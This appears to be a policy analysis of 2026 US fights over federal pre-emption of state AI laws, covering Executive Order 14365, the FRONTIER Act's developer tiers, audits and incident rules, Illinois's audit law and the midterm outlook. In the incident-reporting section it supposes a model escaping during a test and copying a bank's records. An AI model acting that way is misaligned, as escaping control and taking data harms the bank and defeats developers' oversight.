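That November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so judges would decide those challenges. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. States that want the money have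 a reason to change their laws, but they could also argue in court that only Congress may attach such a condition.

The White House also lobbied states directly. In February it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate, calling Fiefia's bill "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably affected the outcome more than any lawsuit could have in that time.

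On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the framework itself changed no law. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the commission's theory that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. EPIC is right that the policy statement would not override state law by itself, because it is only guidance. A court could still find that a particular state duty conflicts with an act of Congress.

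Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on notices and gave opponents of the old law much of what they wanted. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

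Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO union federation among its critics. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption of state law made it harmful overall.

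On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with duties in three tiers. It covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
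| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test would cover companies that the state laws largely leave out. A start-up that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill. It would have only light duties under the state laws, which count a company as a large developer only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million.

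The bill is also stricter about incidents than the state laws are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. If a model escaped during a test and copied a bank's records, its developer would probably have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, while the state laws probably would not require a report. The developer would still have no duty to tell the bank. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer whose framework was 30 days late could be fined $30 million.

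The licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's policy is good enough, which Illinois's auditors can avoid doing. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could demand the unredacted version. But the bill defines acceptable safety as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

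If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days. Any renewal would require new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. This would give developers some of the predictability they lack under the June order on voluntary testing.

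### Illinois's audit under each version

Section 9 of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws. The pre-emption would be narrower than in the June draft, but permanent rather than limited to three years.

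Illinois might argue that its audit rule isn't a "new" obligation because the rule became law before the federal act. A court would probably reject that argument, since the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would set minimum federal protections instead of maximum ones. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act, but the act would override weaker ones. She has not yet published the full text.

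| | Illinois law today | July text | November redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Illinois enforce its own audit rule? | Yes, from 2028 | Probably not | Yes, if it is more protective |
| Can Illinois make the rule stricter later? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who checks the largest developers' policies for adequacy? | Nobody has to | A licensed organisation | Full text not published |

Even under the July text, large developers would be audited annually on terms that closely follow Illinois's. But the federal auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, while the Illinois auditor must also examine the developer's transparency reports and look for misleading statements. Illinois's attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, so the state would mainly lose the power to require more of developers.

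Timing is a bigger problem. Pre-emption would apply as soon as the bill became law, because the July text sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rule from that day, and the federal rule would not apply until March 2028. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready, though it otherwise praised the bill.

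Under the redraft, somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. Illinois's audit covers more subjects than the federal compliance audit, but it doesn't assess whether the developer's policy is adequate. A court might uphold the Illinois rule if it compared only the two audits, but might not if it compared the whole systems.

### After the midterms

After the elections of 3 November, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

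The result makes a ceiling much less likely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, because he had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again.

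Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a competing proposal to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, enters the House in January with proposals of his own.

A floor could pass the House on Democratic votes, but in the Senate it would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects a comprehensive law within a year, but Schruers expects some federal movement.

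States could move sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring back his bill.

### Is the patchwork expensive?

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue rather than lower spending.

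The estimate assumes that without state laws, companies would adopt AI faster, that faster adoption would make them more productive, and that the resulting growth would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If state laws slowed adoption only a tenth as much as Wagener assumed, and the revenue gain shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall from $561 billion to $56 billion. Any gain would also have to exceed the cost of the harm that the state laws prevent.

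The figure is of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act in any case. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but the act would pre-empt only rules for developers in three areas. Schruers's own example of conflicting state laws is that they require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect to do so. The act would not resolve that conflict, because it leaves child safety to the states.

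The three state laws are so alike that a frontier developer can use one safety framework for all of them. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, as New York requires, will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The main extra requirements are registration in New York and Illinois and an audit in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would also require both registration and an audit.

Schruers has a better case about the future. If a dozen states each required a different auditor or test, one framework would no longer be enough, and a federal floor would not stop states from adding such requirements. Companies can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, but not when two states' rules conflict.

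### What would settle it

A court ruling on a state AI law could settle whether the executive branch can override such laws without Congress. If the Justice Department lost, federal legislation would be the only way left to override them. If it won because the state law burdened interstate commerce too heavily, Congress could still impose the same duty nationally. But if it won because a disclosure rule forced companies to speak, the FRONTIER Act's own disclosure rules could be in danger, since the First Amendment binds Congress too.

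Legislators need to know how much each additional state law costs developers to judge whether one national rulebook would be better, which no ruling would settle. They will soon be able to find out, because large developers have followed California's law since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Suppose complying with California's law costs a developer $5 million a year. If New York's adds $200,000, replacing the state laws with a national one would save little. If it adds another $5 million, the industry's warning about fifty states' laws should be taken seriously. Developers already have the figures for California, and Congress could ask for them before it votes.
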